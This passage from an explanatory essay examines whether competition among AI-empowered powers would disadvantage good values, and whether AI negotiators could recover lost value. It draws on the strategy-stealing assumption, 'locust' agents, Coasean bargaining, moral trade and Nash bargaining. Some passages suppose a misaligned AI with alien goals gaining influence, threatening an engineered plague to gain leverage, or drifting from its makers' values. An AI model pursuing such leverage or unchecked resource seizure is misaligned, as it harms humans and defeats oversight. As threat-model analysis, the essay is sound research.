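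This arrangement requires AI systems that do what their owners want, and these may be hard to build. Clicks, for example, are easier to measure than anything good, so an AI that pursues clicks may be easier to build than one that pursues good values. AI alignment research tries to remove this disadvantage. Carlsmith asks whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if that research fully succeeded.

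### The strategy-stealing assumption

There is reason to think competition would not reward the wrong values. An agent that wants a universe of happy people and an agent that wants a universe of paperclips both need energy, computers and security first. They can gather these in the same way and differ only in what they finally build.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Suppose an AI with alien goals controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, had argued that humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and just as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total.

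The argument requires the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if the humans can decide later how to use it, which matters because they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

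No such proof exists for the real world. Christiano thinks the assumption is plausible mainly because most ways of gaining influence involve gathering resources, and an aligned AI can gather them in the same ways and use them for different ends. Some strategies, such as working mainly with people who share one's values, depend on the size of the group, so a majority can copy them from a minority but not the reverse.

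### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail and considers the alignment problem the most important. If people can build powerful AI but cannot give it the goals they choose, building it is a good strategy only for someone who happens to like the goals it ends up with. Carlsmith sets this problem aside and looks for disadvantages that come from the content of good values.

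Moral constraints are the most familiar example, since an agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal cannot copy a rival that does all three. The most effective strategy might also be terrible in itself, for instance if the strongest political system exploits its workers. Many people hope that liberal democracy is both the best system and the strongest, but Carlsmith told ForeCast that the evidence covers only a couple of centuries and few alternatives. If scrupulous agents are in the majority, they can respond without copying their rivals by jointly punishing anyone who breaks the rules, as courts and police do now.

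Good agents may also have dependants to protect. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague, which would give it leverage over humans and any AI that serves them without putting itself at risk. An AI instructed to do whatever a certain person wants is especially dependent on humans, because it needs that person alive to find out what they want. Christiano thinks humans could be protected by storing them and reviving them later, although most people would hate this and he doubts it will ever be necessary. Machines also depend on complicated infrastructure, so they might turn out to be more vulnerable than humans.

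An AI with such instructions is also vulnerable because a rival can change what the person wants instead of killing them. It might be easier to convert people to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of values. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but few would accept living that way.

An agent can also gain an advantage in speed by never stopping to ask whether its strategy causes suffering, even if the answer would horrify it. Saving more gives a related advantage that is easier to quantify. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources invests everything in long-run influence, while humans invest a tenth and spend the rest on their lives. The AI invests 1 unit and the humans 9.9, so the AI's share of long-run influence is about 9%, not 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that a majority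 could reduce by taxing savers. In the comments, Wei Dai called this view too glib. If people would conclude on reflection that the long term matters most, even a one-time advantage could lose them much of the universe's potential value.

Dai also doubted that humans could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. An AI that respects its user's mistaken wishes will do worse than a rival that pursues its own goals. Christiano replied that the user only has to want control of whatever resources turn out to be useful, and can let the AI work out which those are.

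Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but is close enough to the truth to act on. He adds that a large majority can stop a harmful minority instead of copying it. Carlsmith is more worried, but he admitted to a questioner at his talk that it is slightly unfair to search all possible values for the one most troublesome to good agents. A rival with bad aims could have scruples or dependants of its own. Carlsmith's worry applies only if the assumption is false for rivals that are likely to exist, and whether such rivals will exist depends partly on whether competition creates them.

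### Agents that want to burn resources

Carlsmith worries most about rivals with what he calls locust-like values. They want growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake, whereas a paperclip-maker wants resources in order to make something. If burning most of a galaxy would let a spacecraft reach the next one 1% faster, a locust would do it immediately. A paperclip-maker would hesitate, because it couldn't make paperclips from the resources it burned.

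A 1% advantage in speed could bring much more than 1% of the territory. If two powers set out from the same place at the same time, the faster one arrives first everywhere. A fleet travelling at 90.9% of the speed of light would reach a destination a billion light years away about 11 million years before a fleet travelling at 90%. The slower power would get only what the faster one passed by or could not hold.

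Two paperclip-makers in Hanson's race to colonise space could agree to slow down, and both would end up with more paperclips. The locust has no such reason to agree. If bloc B in the two-bloc example is a locust, it values each unit it burns at 1 and cares about nothing else. In open rivalry, A again spends 40 of its 50 units on arms and has 10 left, while the locust burns all 50 of its units and gets a value of 50. If both sides accepted a proposal from A to stop burning resources, the locust's value would fall from 50 to zero.

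A could still negotiate a truce with the locust. This would free the 40 units A spends on arming, and under the Nash bargaining solution the two sides would split this gain equally. A would then use 30 units, and the locust would burn 70. By A's values, the lost share would fall from 90% to 70%, compared with 45% after a peace with the original bloc B. Agreement therefore helps A less than it would with B, and A has to give the locust 20 of the freed units to get it. Even this smaller benefit assumes that the locust can burn resources harmlessly. If it loves building weapons, A cannot safely disarm next to it, and no bargain will free the 40 units.

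In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith said he disliked the word "locust" because it makes agents that people might still bargain with sound like enemies or pests. The term covers a range of agents that put some intrinsic value on things like power or speed. The closer an agent is to the extreme end of that range, the worse the bargaining position of anyone who wants to use the resources for something else. Successful locusts would need spaceships, a deep understanding of physics and probably superhuman intelligence, unlike the insects, which eat without planning.

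A locust world might therefore contain some value. Nobody knows whether every intelligent mind that models itself and its surroundings is conscious, or whether evolution could remove consciousness. If they are all conscious, this world would have plenty of consciousness, although those minds might suffer. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure and beauty, and notes that missiles are highly functional but not especially beautiful.

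### Would locusts take everything?

One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought that unrestrained locusts would cost only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The estimate depends on defence dominance, a condition in which whoever reaches resources first can protect them cheaply. Targets in space are far apart and expensive to reach quickly, so an attacker might have to spend far more than the defender. The commenter gave defence dominance a probability of about 80%. If locusts take nothing when defence is dominant and everything when it is not, the expected loss is

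0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 100% = 20%.

This figure is an average over two extreme outcomes. Someone who accepts it thinks there is a one-in-five chance of losing more than 90%, so they should largely disagree with the statement in the June 2026 poll. The figure also depends on locusts existing and nobody restraining them. If there is only a 50% chance that they arise, the expected loss is 10%.

The zero in the formula is harder to justify. When defence is dominant, whoever reaches resources first can keep them, and that could be the locusts. If they reach a share *s* of the resources before anyone else, the expected loss becomes 20% + 80% × *s*. This is 60% if they reach half first, and above 90% if they reach more than seven eighths first.

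The start of the race therefore matters a great deal. Christiano argues that delays of a few decades hardly affect how much of the universe humanity can reach, because astronomical changes take far longer. This is a good argument about the total, but not about how rivals divide it. If two equally fast fleets leave the same star ten years apart, the first arrives everywhere ten years earlier, and under defence dominance it keeps what it finds. The commenter also listed a race to launch probes as a separate threat, about as serious as locusts.

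Careful agents could respond by stealing the strategy. They could launch just as early, have their probes secure territory, and decide later how to use it. But they would have to trust the probes to wait and obey, perhaps for millions of years, without yet knowing how to make such probes reliable, and they could not easily call the probes back. If a distant colony later began to torture its inhabitants, defence dominance would also protect the colony from anyone who wanted to stop the torture.

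Defence may also reduce the value available to the first to arrive. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge incoming fire, in which case their owners would have to build smaller, less productive ones. If this reduces value by a quarter whenever defence is dominant, the expected loss doubles to 40%.

Vacuum decay is a more extreme threat. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if someone could trigger a collapse to a lower one, the collapse would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. According to the commenter, the best-informed people they had heard from put the chance that this is possible at around 40%. If somebody always triggers the collapse where it is possible, and whether it is possible is independent of defence dominance, the expected loss rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52%. The commenter counted vacuum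 decay separately because triggering it wins no resources, so an ordinary locust has little reason to do it. If someone triggers it in only a tenth of the worlds where it is possible, the expected loss is about 23%.

If locusts are already competing, the 20% figure is thus closer to a minimum than to a central estimate. It might still be too high overall, since nobody has shown that locusts are likely to appear.

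### Whether selection on values ever stops

Somebody could build locusts, but competition might also gradually produce them from agents that began with other values. The latter depends on whether agents' values continue to affect their success.

Some people expect that once agents are sophisticated enough, their values will stop affecting how well they compete. An agent that loves leisure can see that resting now will leave it with fewer resources, so it can work as hard as any workaholic until its position is secure, and rest afterwards. If every agent does this, competition won't favor some values over others.

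But the leisure-lover must make sure that its future self, its copies and its successors still love leisure. Empires have often founded colonies that later broke away. An agent that does not mind what its successors value can skip the checks, expand more freely and adopt new designs before anyone understands them. Suppose checking lowers a careful lineage's growth factor by 10% in each generation. After 22 generations, it will be less than a tenth the size of a careless lineage that started out equal. The careless lineage's values will also have drifted in many directions by then, so selection will have more variety to act on.

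AI systems might avoid this disadvantage, because software can copy itself exactly and may be able to inspect its copies' thoughts. Those who expect selection to continue reply that today's AI systems have no separate component that stores their goals, so nobody can preserve those goals by leaving one part untouched while redesigning the rest. They add that the most powerful human societies are not those that most strictly control what their members think. This comparison is rather weak, since no society has been able to copy its citizens' minds. Selection also favors faithfulness to some extent, because agents that produce faithful successors have more descendants like themselves. The likely result is imperfect faithfulness.

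The number of generations matters as much as the growth lost to checking in each one. If the careful lineage falls 10% further behind its rival each generation, it is still 81% as large after two generations. Selection may therefore have little effect if settlers make only a few long flights, as in the objection to Hanson's model, or if new AI designs soon bring little benefit.

Drift in values is not always bad by the standards of the people who came before. Christiano is about ten times less worried about ordinary change between generations than about other kinds of drift, partly because people today got their values through many such changes. He would not trust a change produced by a computer search for whatever argument best converts people.

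One writer who thinks continued selection is at least 30% likely finds it somewhat reassuring, because competition would weed out fanatical paperclip-makers along with everyone else who insists on perfectly faithful successors. The survivors might resemble an alien species with a history somewhat like ours. The writer guesses that a future under such beings would be 10% as good as one in which humans stay in control. That is a 90% loss, the poll's threshold. Nobody can describe these beings, however, and the writer thinks people could get a better outcome by choosing carefully which AI systems to create as successors.

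Carlsmith expects selection to favour agents that come to value power and growth for their own sake. He doubts that greater intelligence would prevent this, even if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover. On ForeCast, he imagined a branch of mathematics in which being wrong makes a mind more powerful. Selection for intelligence would tend to produce minds that get mathematics right, but strong enough selection for power would produce minds that get that one branch wrong. If acting morally reduces a mind's power, selection for power could likewise produce minds that get morality wrong.

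### Whether competition could favour good values

Human beings evolved their capacity for friendship, curiosity and love through long and brutal competition. Optimists about a world of many AIs argue that evolution favoured affection between allies and anger at cheats because a group that works together usually beats the same number of individuals who fight each other. Ideas such as justice and honour helped much larger groups to cooperate. On this view, a society of competing AIs might develop something similar for the same reasons.

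Fierce competition also doesn't have to make everyone alike. A great many species of plankton coexist, even though they compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which limits its success. Carlsmith similarly argues that competitiveness is not a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in the sea but loses on land. One kind of locust therefore wouldn't necessarily take over everything.

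Cooperation evolves only under certain conditions, however, and AI could remove several of them. Agents benefit most from cooperating when they have roughly equal power, meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. AIs might have better memories than humans and be able to read each other's thoughts, which would make cheating difficult. But loyalty and a sense of justice would be less useful if no one cheated. AIs might also be able to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, in which case they would not need a general rule against it. And if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, it would no longer need allies.

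Even under good conditions, this argument supports only part of what people value. Competition rewards kindness toward those who can repay it or punish mistreatment. It gives an agent little reason to care for animals, or for humans who have become too weak to offer anything in return. Markets have the same limitation, because they satisfy buyers' preferences in proportion to what each buyer spends. If AIs with strange tastes hold most of the wealth, even a well-functioning market will mostly serve those tastes.

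The history of evolution is also a less reliable guide than it seems. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith described a small fish that gives rise to a middle-sized fish, which must decide whether to create a big one. The middle fish might reason that making bigger fish has gone well so far, since it produced the middle fish, but the big fish will eat it. Whatever a long process of selection produces will tend to approve of the process up to that point, but that is no reason for it to want the process to continue.

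### Restraint and its dangers

If agreement cannot satisfy locusts, the alternative is to prevent them from competing. Carlsmith considers stopping anyone from creating agents with such values, and keeping those agents too small to outgrow everyone else. Both are much easier before any such agent has power, and ordinary rivals could agree on them because a locust takeover would be bad for them all. More general measures would limit space colonisation, population growth, military build-up or technology.

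Carlsmith finds these measures frightening. He compares them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one of them would overthrow him. Someone would have to decide which new kinds of mind are too dangerous to exist before those minds had done anything wrong. They would also need enough power to enforce that decision everywhere. People who support such control usually imagine the version they would like best, but the control they get might be totalitarian.

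Even a well-meaning authority that suppressed competition could bring stagnation. Guilds and monopolies keep newcomers out and then have little reason to improve. Much of humanity's moral and scientific progress has come from open competition between ideas and ways of life, and that progress might be suppressed too. Carlsmith does not want to preserve present-day morality, which he considers incoherent and badly applied. He hopes later generations will reach conclusions that would make people today uncomfortable.

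Competition may be impossible to restrain thoroughly. Selection also takes place inside organisations, cultures and individual minds, and a world government would have factions of its own. The most pessimistic writers think that ending competition would require totalitarian control at every level. Carlsmith answers that societies do not need to end all of it. Modern economies already ban violence and fraud while letting firms compete on price, and a future society could likewise restrain only the most dangerous forms.

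The worse unrestrained competition would be, the more risk is worth taking to restrain it. Suppose, to simplify, that restraint either works perfectly or ends in a tyranny that destroys all value. If locusts would destroy 20% of the future's value, restraint is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 80%. If they would destroy 90%, a chance above 10% is enough. Estimates of defence dominance therefore matter for policy now, although the battles may be millions of years away.

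Restraint could also leave a civilisation unprepared for outsiders. If humanity gave up rapid growth and then met aliens who had not, it would probably lose to them. Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for any aliens to be within reach.

Carlsmith himself thinks the best futures require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least from locust-like values, despite the risks. He is optimistic that rivals can coordinate to avoid much of the waste, but he suspects that the strategy-stealing assumption is false in important ways. He thinks a locust world might be tolerable, perhaps as mixed as nature is today, but that the chance of it being extremely bad is too high to let competition run unchecked.

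## The view that AI negotiators could recover most of the loss

Carlsmith's optimism that rivals can avoid much of the waste depends on their reaching agreements and keeping them. Some people expect AI to make both much easier. Ozzie Gooen suggests that AIs could negotiate for rival powers, and the case for this comes from economics. When two parties are destroying something that both value, some deal would leave both better off. People often miss such deals because finding, negotiating and enforcing them takes more time and money than the deals are worth. If AI systems could do this work with very little of either, rivals might make nearly every deal that benefits them all.

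### The Coase theorem

The economist Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, imagined a farmer whose neighbour's cattle stray into the crops. The first steer destroys one ton of crops a year, the second two more, the third three more and the fourth four more. A ton sells for $1.

If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, a third steer adds $3 to the yearly costs, and the cattle-raiser will keep it only if the extra meat is worth that much more. If the law lets cattle roam freely, the farmer would pay up to $3 to get rid of the third steer, so a cattle-raiser who keeps it gives up that money. The steer costs the cattle-raiser $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only who pays whom.

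Bargainers can also find solutions that a simple rule on damages would miss. Say the farmer spends $10 a year to grow a crop worth $12, the cattle destroy $3 worth of it, and the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage. With that payment, the farmer makes $2 a year. If the cattle-raiser instead pays the farmer $2.50 a year to leave the land unplanted, both are 50 cents better off.

George Stigler, another economist, formulated and named the Coase theorem. If everybody's rights are clear, bargaining costs nothing and the parties can enforce their agreements, they will reach the arrangement that produces the most total value, whoever held the rights at the start. The rights must be clear because nobody can sell a right until both sides know who has it. Enforcement matters because the farmer will not pay for a smaller herd if the cattle-raiser can take the money and keep the steer.

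Coase called the assumption of costless transactions "very unrealistic". People who want to make a deal must find each other, explain their terms, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. If all this costs more than they would gain, they will not make the deal. When factory smoke affects a great many people, Coase thought that government regulation might well do better than private bargains. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he called the theorem "infamous" and a "stepping stone" toward studying economies in which transactions do cost something. In those economies the starting rights matter a great deal, because people mostly end up with the rights the law gave them.

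Blocs A and B would each gain 44 points from a Coasean bargain that replaced their arms race with peace. Proponents of AI negotiators think AI could bring the world much closer to the conditions under which the blocs would make that deal.

### Which costs AI could lower

Most of the work behind a deal is learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could do all this at very low cost. For example, a person looking for a flat or a supplier has to stop after a few candidates, whereas an agent can evaluate thousands.

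An agent must also know what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, wants. This is fairly easy when the principal is selling a house and wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer may care about dozens of things, including some they have never put into words. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an assistant that notices that a buyer favours houses with large windows near parks, and prompts the buyer to think about how much light and greenery matter. A government's aims are harder to learn than a house buyer's, partly because its ministries disagree about them.

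Better knowledge of preferences would make some old ideas practical. In 1962, the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure that can match workers with employers so that no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Most online job markets do not use it because everyone would have to rank all their options, which is exhausting when there are thousands. An AI agent could easily do the ranking for them.

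People often settle because they want to get on with something else, whereas an agent can start early, run many negotiations at once and keep going for months. It can also ask questions that its principal would rather not ask. A job applicant, for example, may avoid asking about maternity leave because the employer might infer that she plans to have a child. If both sides commit their agents in advance to go through every legal question and pass on only the relevant answers, the employer can't infer anything from the question.

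Enforcement could become cheaper too. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a market in which each author's agent finds buyers through shared protocols, agrees on a price within preset terms, and controls access to the work. An author who can withhold the work from anyone who hasn't paid will seldom need to go to court.

Some of these savings would help rival powers more than others. Two blocs in an arms race already know whom they need to negotiate with, so they would gain more from cheaper ways to check compliance and from learning which concessions one side could easily make and the other would value highly.

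### Krier's proposal

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, presents the most ambitious version of the idea. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their preferences in detail and can bargain with millions of other agents. He uses this scenario to argue against the assumption that only a central authority can manage advanced AI and the conflicts it brings.

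One of his examples is a delivery truck choosing a route. You live on a street it might use, and your child has asthma. Your agent broadcasts a price for driving past, your neighbours' agents do the same, and the truck's agent works out whether paying this "clean air fee" is cheaper than taking another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital quickly, the agents drop the price to zero or pay other drivers to clear the road.

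An invented example shows why this could beat a general rule. Suppose that forty households each ask for 5 pence, which is what the fumes cost them, so the fee is £2. If the detour would cost the truck £3, it pays the fee and drives through, whereas a ban on trucks would waste £1. If the detour would cost £1, it goes round, whereas free access would waste £1. No council could set the right rule for each truck, and nobody would negotiate over 5 pence themselves.

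A harder case is a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and needs every nearby homeowner to agree. Any one of them could refuse unless paid a huge sum. Krier suggests that the owners pool their agents. Each owner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, the software turns these into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and every owner gets the same price. Krier argues that an owner who exaggerated their minimum would then only risk losing the deal.

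This doesn't quite solve the problem. If all the owners get the same payment, it has to be at least as high as the most reluctant owner demands. Suppose that ten owners would accept between £20,000 and £60,000 each, and the developer would pay up to £1 million in total. If the owners answer honestly, each gets £60,000. If the most reluctant owner claims £90,000 instead, the deal still goes through, for £900,000, and that owner gets £30,000 more. Krier also proposes to charge owners a regular percentage of whatever price they claim, which would make exaggeration more expensive. But faster negotiation does not remove the temptation to exaggerate, which exists because the developer doesn't know the lowest price each owner would accept.

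Someone also has to decide who holds which rights before the bargaining starts. If residents have a right to clean air, the truck driver pays them. If drivers have a right to the road, the residents must pay the driver to stay away. According to the theorem, both starting points lead to the same traffic. Krier points out that in practice they may not, because wealth affects what people can pay. A poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a rich factory the right to pollute at a low price. Krier would begin with the rights that centuries of law have already settled and leave changes to democratic politics.

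He leaves several other tasks to the state. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to make it pay. The state also defines property and enforces criminal law. It forbids actions whose possible harm is too great to price, such as releasing a deadly pathogen, instead of leaving them to bargaining.

The main difficulty in applying the proposal to a multipolar world is that it relies on courts, and no court stands above the powers. Krier discusses a version of this problem within a country, where rulers cannot credibly promise not to abuse their power later because nobody can hold them to the contract. He suggests that public records of every deal and automated audits would make abuse harder to hide, but exposing a broken promise would not by itself stop it. He mentions disputes between states only as something his system might one day help with. Rival powers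 would need some other way to enforce their agreements.

Negotiation may also fail when there are many parties, even if it is easy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate jobs and thereby reduce demand for other firms' products. The firms would do better together if they all automated less, but each one does best by automating, regardless of what the others do. An agreement to automate less would therefore not hold, even if negotiating it took no effort. If this also applies to great powers, two or three should be able to agree more easily than fifty.

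### The new costs that agents bring

Lower transaction costs can make a market worse. When AI writes a customised cover letter in seconds, applicants send far more of them, and employers have more trouble finding the right person. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. It is sensible for each applicant to send more letters, but employers have to read the extra ones.

The letters also become less informative. A careful application used to show that someone really wanted the job, because it took an evening to write. One reader of Krier's essay objected for this reason that some transaction costs are worth keeping. Some costs may have to be reintroduced, for instance by charging a small fee for each social media post. The internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for each page they collect.

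Sellers will also respond to clever buyers. The internet mostly failed to make prices for the same product nearly equal, though many economists expected it to because comparing prices had become so easy. Shahidi and colleagues think firms may respond to AI shoppers by hiding the true price in more elaborate ways, and that agents that learn exactly what each customer likes could make products harder to compare and keep prices further apart. Cheap agents also make it easier for one person to pose as thousands, so markets will need better proof of identity.

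Agents also use resources and lose information when they work together. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) adds up these burdens for each step of a task: computing and delay, handoffs between agents, information lost in summaries, gradual changes in meaning, checking, and oversight. If each handoff preserved 95% of what a principal meant, only about 60% would remain after ten handoffs.

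Shahidi and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether the overall effect on welfare will be positive. They also leave out AI that far surpasses humans at everything, the kind that matters most for the long-term future. Some of the problems they list, such as floods of cover letters, would hardly affect a few great powers. Concealment would affect them more, because a power that expects a superhuman inspector will also put superhuman effort into hiding things.

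### Attempts to build the machinery

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, is trying to develop some of what AI agents would need to trust each other. Its *Scaling Trust* programme has nearly £50 million for open-source tools, basic research and competitions. The competitions will take place in an "Arena", a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trade with each other, operate machines and sell real products.

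In the programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), its director Alex Obadia says that to represent people well, agents need loyalty to their users' preferences, enough intelligence for the task, and ways to deal safely with other agents that have competing aims. The programme concentrates on the last of these and divides the work into four steps. An agent turns its user's vague wishes into precise requirements, negotiates shared terms with the other agents, chooses or designs a secure procedure for carrying out those terms, and reports back in a form the user can check.

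Some tools would allow deals that human negotiators cannot make. Verifiable forgetting would let an agent prove cryptographically that it has kept only the information the parties agreed it could keep. Today, a company that shows its accounts to a possible buyer has to trust the buyer to delete them if the sale falls through. Agents could also read each other's code and simulate how the other would behave, and an agent might bind itself to a future action in a way the other side can verify.

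Rival AI developers could use such tools to check each other's compliance while revealing less. For example, an inspecting agent could confirm that a training run was within the agreed limit, and then provably forget everything else. The technology is not ready for most uses of this kind. ARIA describes advanced cryptography as still impractical for many applications, while secure hardware already works but gives weaker guarantees. Neither can show that a country has no hidden data centre. That requires evidence from the physical world, which the programme also wants to make more trustworthy.

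Other researchers are working on the contracts themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), for example, develops ways for AI agents to write and carry out their own agreements.

### Moral trade

Making deals easier to reach mainly reduces waste. To reduce mismatch, the parties need deals that give each side more of what it considers good without changing anyone's values.

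The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Both are pleased with the result, though neither has changed the other's mind about ethics. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for trade that differences in moral views make possible. In the purest cases, both sides think the trade makes the world better.

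People can trade in this way even when they want opposite things. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still make sense if both are somewhat overconfident about their own side. Suppose each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then expects the two political donations together to help their cause as much as an unopposed $500 donation would. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their own campaign.

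Real examples are rare. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. In 2012, the site Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the matched money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably because of legal uncertainty.

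Ord thinks the main obstacle is trust, because Victoria needs to know both that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he would not have stopped anyway. Monitoring and penalties help with the first but not the second, because nobody can observe what Paul would have done without the deal. AI negotiators might do better here than people. If Victoria's agent could run a copy of Paul's agent without making the offer, it could see what the copy did, provided the copy could not tell it was being tested.

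Moral trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who does not care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop offering such payments if they clearly do more harm than good, but he thinks the problem could use up a significant part of the gains in some areas. A trade may also be bad by the standards of people who took no part in it. Ord doubts that moral trade could ever be as valuable as ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible.

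### Why trade might grow after advanced AI

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about moral trade in the long run. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), they think trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach a future that captures most of the achievable value, though only under the right conditions. They think it is much less likely that nearly everyone will come to share the correct moral view and act on it.

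Their central example is a society in which most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, so both would get nearly everything they want. In the two-bloc example, if one unit out of 100 fully satisfied B, A could use the other 99, and A's lost share would be less than 1%.

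Some reasons for trade would weaken. Investors often trade because they disagree about the future, and they may disagree less once they all have superintelligent advice. But other differences would remain. Groups might want different things from space, such as habitable planets or beautiful regions to preserve. Some might care especially about our solar system, while others would be just as happy with distant galaxies. Impatient groups could trade with patient ones, and cautious groups could trade with those willing to claim a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

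Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect several of today's obstacles to shrink. Superintelligence might make contracts practically unbreakable, so parties would no longer need to trust each other. Making a deal would take few resources compared with gains on the scale of galaxies, and vast numbers of AI delegates could spend as long as necessary looking for deals that humans would never think of.

The parties do not always have to divide the resources. Suppose one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom. If they split the resources, half goes to blissful beings with no wisdom and half to wise beings with no particular bliss. They could instead create beings who are both very blissful and very wise, and each group might value the whole population almost as much as its own ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a hybrid good. It reduces mismatch because the same resources serve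 both sets of values.

Hybrid goods work badly when each side's ideal is very specific. If one group wants as much as possible of one exact kind of experience, and another wants a different kind, any mixture may be nearly worthless to both. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore expect the smallest gains between groups with linear values, who always want more resources and want to use them in the one best way. Groups whose values seem similar can also have little to trade. Two people who both care about worship, but of different gods, may find no activity that serves both, though either could probably make a good deal with an environmentalist.

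The timing of the bargaining could also matter. People who mostly want a comfortable life might agree now to let others have the distant galaxies in return for modest wealth. Once they are enormously rich, whatever they still want may be something they can never have enough of, and they would then bargain harder for it.

These arguments have made MacAskill more optimistic, but he still doesn't expect a near-ideal future. He used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Some of the arguments in the essay moved him closer to 10%, and after studying them in more depth he settled on 5–10%. He remains cautious partly because threats could undo the gains from trade.

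### Dividing the gains

Negotiators who find several good deals must still agree on one. Among the deals that leave neither side worse off than no deal, the Nash bargaining solution picks the one with the largest product of gains. John Nash proposed this rule in 1950 and proved that it alone meets four conditions. It never picks a deal when another would be better for both sides. It treats the parties equally if their positions are identical. The result does not depend on the units in which each side measures value, so A cannot get more by declaring that everything matters ten times as much to it. And if a deal that the parties would not have chosen becomes impossible, their choice stays the same. Nash's solution can also result from bargaining in which neither side sets out to follow the rule. In models where two equally patient sides take turns making offers, the outcome approaches his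 solution as the time between offers shrinks.

With a disagreement point of (11, 11), an even division gives each bloc 55. If the blocs discover a hybrid use of resources worth 0.8 per unit to each and devote all 100 units to it, each gets 80, and the product of their gains rises from 44 × 44 = 1,936 to 69 × 69 = 4,761. Any hybrid worth more than 0.55 per unit to each would leave both blocs better off than the even division.

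How much each bloc gets from a deal depends on what it could get without one. Suppose that A has better weapons and could secure 31 points instead of 11 if the talks failed, while B would still get 11. Every division of the resources gives the two blocs 110 points in total, and the Nash solution splits the gain from a deal equally. That gain is 110 − 31 − 11 = 68, or 34 each, so A gets 65 and B gets 45. A uses about 61 of the 100 units of resources.

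| Type of deal | Value without a deal (A, B) | Value with the deal (A, B) | Lost share by A's values | Lost share by B's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 11, 11 | 55, 55 | 45% | 45% |
| Division, A stronger | 31, 11 | 65, 45 | 35% | 55% |
| Hybrid use | 11, 11 | 80, 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Hybrid use, A stronger | 31, 11 | 80, 80 | 20% | 20% |

Whether AI negotiators could recover most of the loss therefore depends on the hybrid. An even division eliminates waste, which recovers 44 of the 89 points each bloc loses under open rivalry, or just under half. The hybrid recovers 69, or 78%, because it also removes more than half of the mismatch. If a locust replaced B, no such hybrid would exist, because nobody can both burn a unit of resources and build something with it.

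In the last row of the table, A's stronger position no longer gets it anything, because A would gain only 0.2 from moving one unit from the hybrid use to its own preferred use, while B would lose 0.7. Under Nash's rule, that exchange is worth making only if A could secure more than about 60 points without a deal. A very good hybrid therefore makes both power and the mismatch matter less.

Without a hybrid, every point that A adds to what it could get without a deal, or removes from what B could get, is worth half a point to A in the final division, starting with the first. Both blocs therefore have a reason to arm before they negotiate, even if they expect to reach an agreement. If each spends 10 units on weapons and neither gains an advantage, they will divide the remaining 80 units evenly and get 44 each instead of 55. Coase noticed that his cattle-raiser might similarly enlarge the herd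 just to make the farmer pay more for shrinking it, but he dismissed such manoeuvres as preliminaries that do not affect the final arrangement. That is reasonable for steers, which the cattle-raiser can sell again, but the blocs cannot get back what they have spent on weapons. To save those resources, their negotiators would have to reach an agreement before the arming starts.

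## The view that values matter more than the number of powers

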